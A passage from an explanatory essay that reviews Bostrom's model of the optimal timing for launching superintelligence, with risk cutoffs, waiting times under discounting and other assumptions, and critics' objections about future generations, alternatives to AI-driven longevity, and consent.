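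AI probably would not halve the death rate as soon as it arrived, because new treatments need trials and take time to spread. If the medical gains started ten years after AI arrived, the break-even figure would still be 0.59 points, because delaying AI by a year would also delay those gains by a year. If AI cut the death rate by only a tenth, the figure would be 0.29 points. The break-even figure therefore depends much more on the size of the medical gains than on how soon they follow.

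### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom considers a much larger medical benefit and counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability x then raises life expectancy as long as

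(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or x is below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 33 percent.

These are cutoffs for launching now or never. Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m0 and m1 be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, which he sets at 2.5 and 0.07 percent, and let r be the rate at which the risk falls. Waiting is worthwhile for as long as the risk is above

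(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

Suppose the risk of dying in the launch is 20 percent and research reduces it by a tenth each year. Another year of research then lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. During that year 2.5 percent of people die, but a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so about 2 percent of people lose their chance of a very long life because of the wait. This loss nearly equals the gain from lower risk. Under the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 19 percent, which takes eight months.

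The table adds Bostrom's other assumptions one at a time. The waiting times are his and assume that the risk falls by a tenth each year. The cutoffs in the lower three rows follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Risk cutoff, now or never | Best wait if the initial risk is 20% | Best wait if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3 percent discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
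| Also, life after AI is twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years |
| Also, extra years lose value (γ = 0.26) | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting has the largest effect on the cutoff because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. It also lengthens the best wait, because it reduces the gain from a successful launch more than it reduces the loss of the next few decades of life if the launch failed. If life after AI were far better, discounting would shorten the wait, since impatient people would want the better life sooner.

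The assumption that life becomes twice as good is strong if the improvement comes from consumption alone. In Jones's model with γ = 2, even infinite consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better. With log utility, consumption would have to rise 400-fold to double the value of a year. Better health and recovered abilities, which Bostrom also has in mind, are a more plausible source of such a gain.

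The γ of 0.26 in the last row measures how quickly extra years of life lose value, while the γ that Lucas, Barro and Jones use measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. Bostrom takes the 0.26 from studies in health economics. At that value, doubling someone's discounted years of life makes them worth 1.67 times as much to that person, instead of twice as much. This is compatible with any view about how quickly extra consumption loses value. Barro's 4 would make no sense in this formula, because if γ were 1 or more, dying immediately would be infinitely bad, and people would refuse to launch today at any risk above zero.

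The best wait is longer when safety research moves at a moderate speed than when it is very slow or very fast, because waiting achieves little when research is very slow and a short wait is enough when it is very fast. Under the assumptions in the last row and with an initial risk of 50 percent, the best wait is 4.4 years if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, 8.4 years at 10 percent, and 1.6 years at 90 percent.

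Bostrom expects research to speed up once developers have a finished system to study, and to slow down again after they solve the easier problems. If so, the best plan is often to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Bostrom's main model places all the danger at launch, whereas Gan's model, which favours early pauses, also includes the danger of running a system during the pause. The best time to pause therefore depends partly on whether developers can contain a powerful system while they study it.

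Bostrom's death rate also overstates how many people would die during a short pause. A rate of 2.5 percent a year matches an average of 40 remaining years of life, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. Most people alive today are unlikely to die in the next few years, but their risk of dying rises with age. At the current death rate and without discounting, his formula makes it best to wait until the risk from AI falls to about 6 percent, instead of 19 percent. That threshold would rise as today's population aged, but if the risk started at 20 percent, the best wait would still be several years instead of eight months.

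The best launch date also differs from person to person. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they are less able to wait or have less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best date earlier. This assumes that the benefits reach them. One reader objected that if only billionaires received the treatments, average life expectancy would hardly change.

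### Future generations

Most of the criticism concerns the people Bostrom leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper ignores everyone not yet born. He also objects that it reduces the interests of the living mostly to their own well-being, although many people, himself included, care what happens after they die. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey.

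Similar objections appeared when Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong. A commenter, habryka, argued that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily. He added that, under Bostrom's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality.

Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be part of a reasonable view and is worth examining separately, though he doesn't consider it correct on its own. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. For example, they spend much more on services for the present population than on preventing climate change, and they leave debts for later generations to pay.

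This may well be true, but even a modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer delay, because existing people lose little by waiting longer than is best for them. Another commenter reran Bostrom's simplest timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. The longer wait reduced life expectancy from 1,120 to 1,008 years and the risk at launch from about 19 to 6 percent.

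In 2003, Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion by counting everyone who might ever live. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years would lose almost none of the time that extinction would. He estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. He also noted then that someone who cared only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, so the 2026 paper develops his earlier position more than it reverses it.

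Jones includes future generations but treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower his cutoffs. Using the same equivalence, one of Bostrom's readers objected that Bostrom's 97 percent cutoff would also justify killing 97 percent of people so the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people at random may be wrong for reasons that don't apply to allowing technology to advance.

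### Other routes to longer life

A delay causes only the deaths that AI would have prevented and nothing else prevents in the meantime. Several commenters complained that Bostrom doesn't estimate the chance of a breakthrough against ageing in the next few decades without superintelligence. Others suggested cryonics, the preservation of bodies or brains in the hope that later technology can revive them.

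Bostrom agrees that progress in slowing ageing or in cryonics would make a longer wait worthwhile. He argues that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would harm existing people no more than waiting less than 10 years would today. But he thinks progress on ageing has been slow so far, and he notes that very few people sign up for cryonics. A long wait would also expose people to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that superintelligence might help prevent.

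Less powerful AI might provide some of the medical benefit. If existing models stayed in use during a pause and achieved half the reduction in mortality that Jones assumes, the half point that lives contribute to the break-even calculation would shrink to about a quarter of a point. Bostrom mentions this possibility as a further reason to pause as late as possible, when the available models would be most useful to medicine.

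### Consent and policy

Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or become permanent. Häggström considers this disclaimer inadequate. He fears that policymakers will take the paper as an argument for speed, while Bostrom can still say he never recommended it. Jan Kulveit made a similar prediction on the forum, and Bostrom conceded that it was plausible.

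Häggström also criticises the paper for not addressing consent. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Kulveit made a related complaint, that in the surgery comparison a planner makes the decision instead of the patient. Bostrom replied that patients make the final decision about an operation but still benefit from an analysis of the odds, and that such an analysis is useful for AI too, whoever decides. Another commenter objected that an operation endangers only the patient, while launching superintelligence would endanger everyone, including people who had refused and people not yet born.
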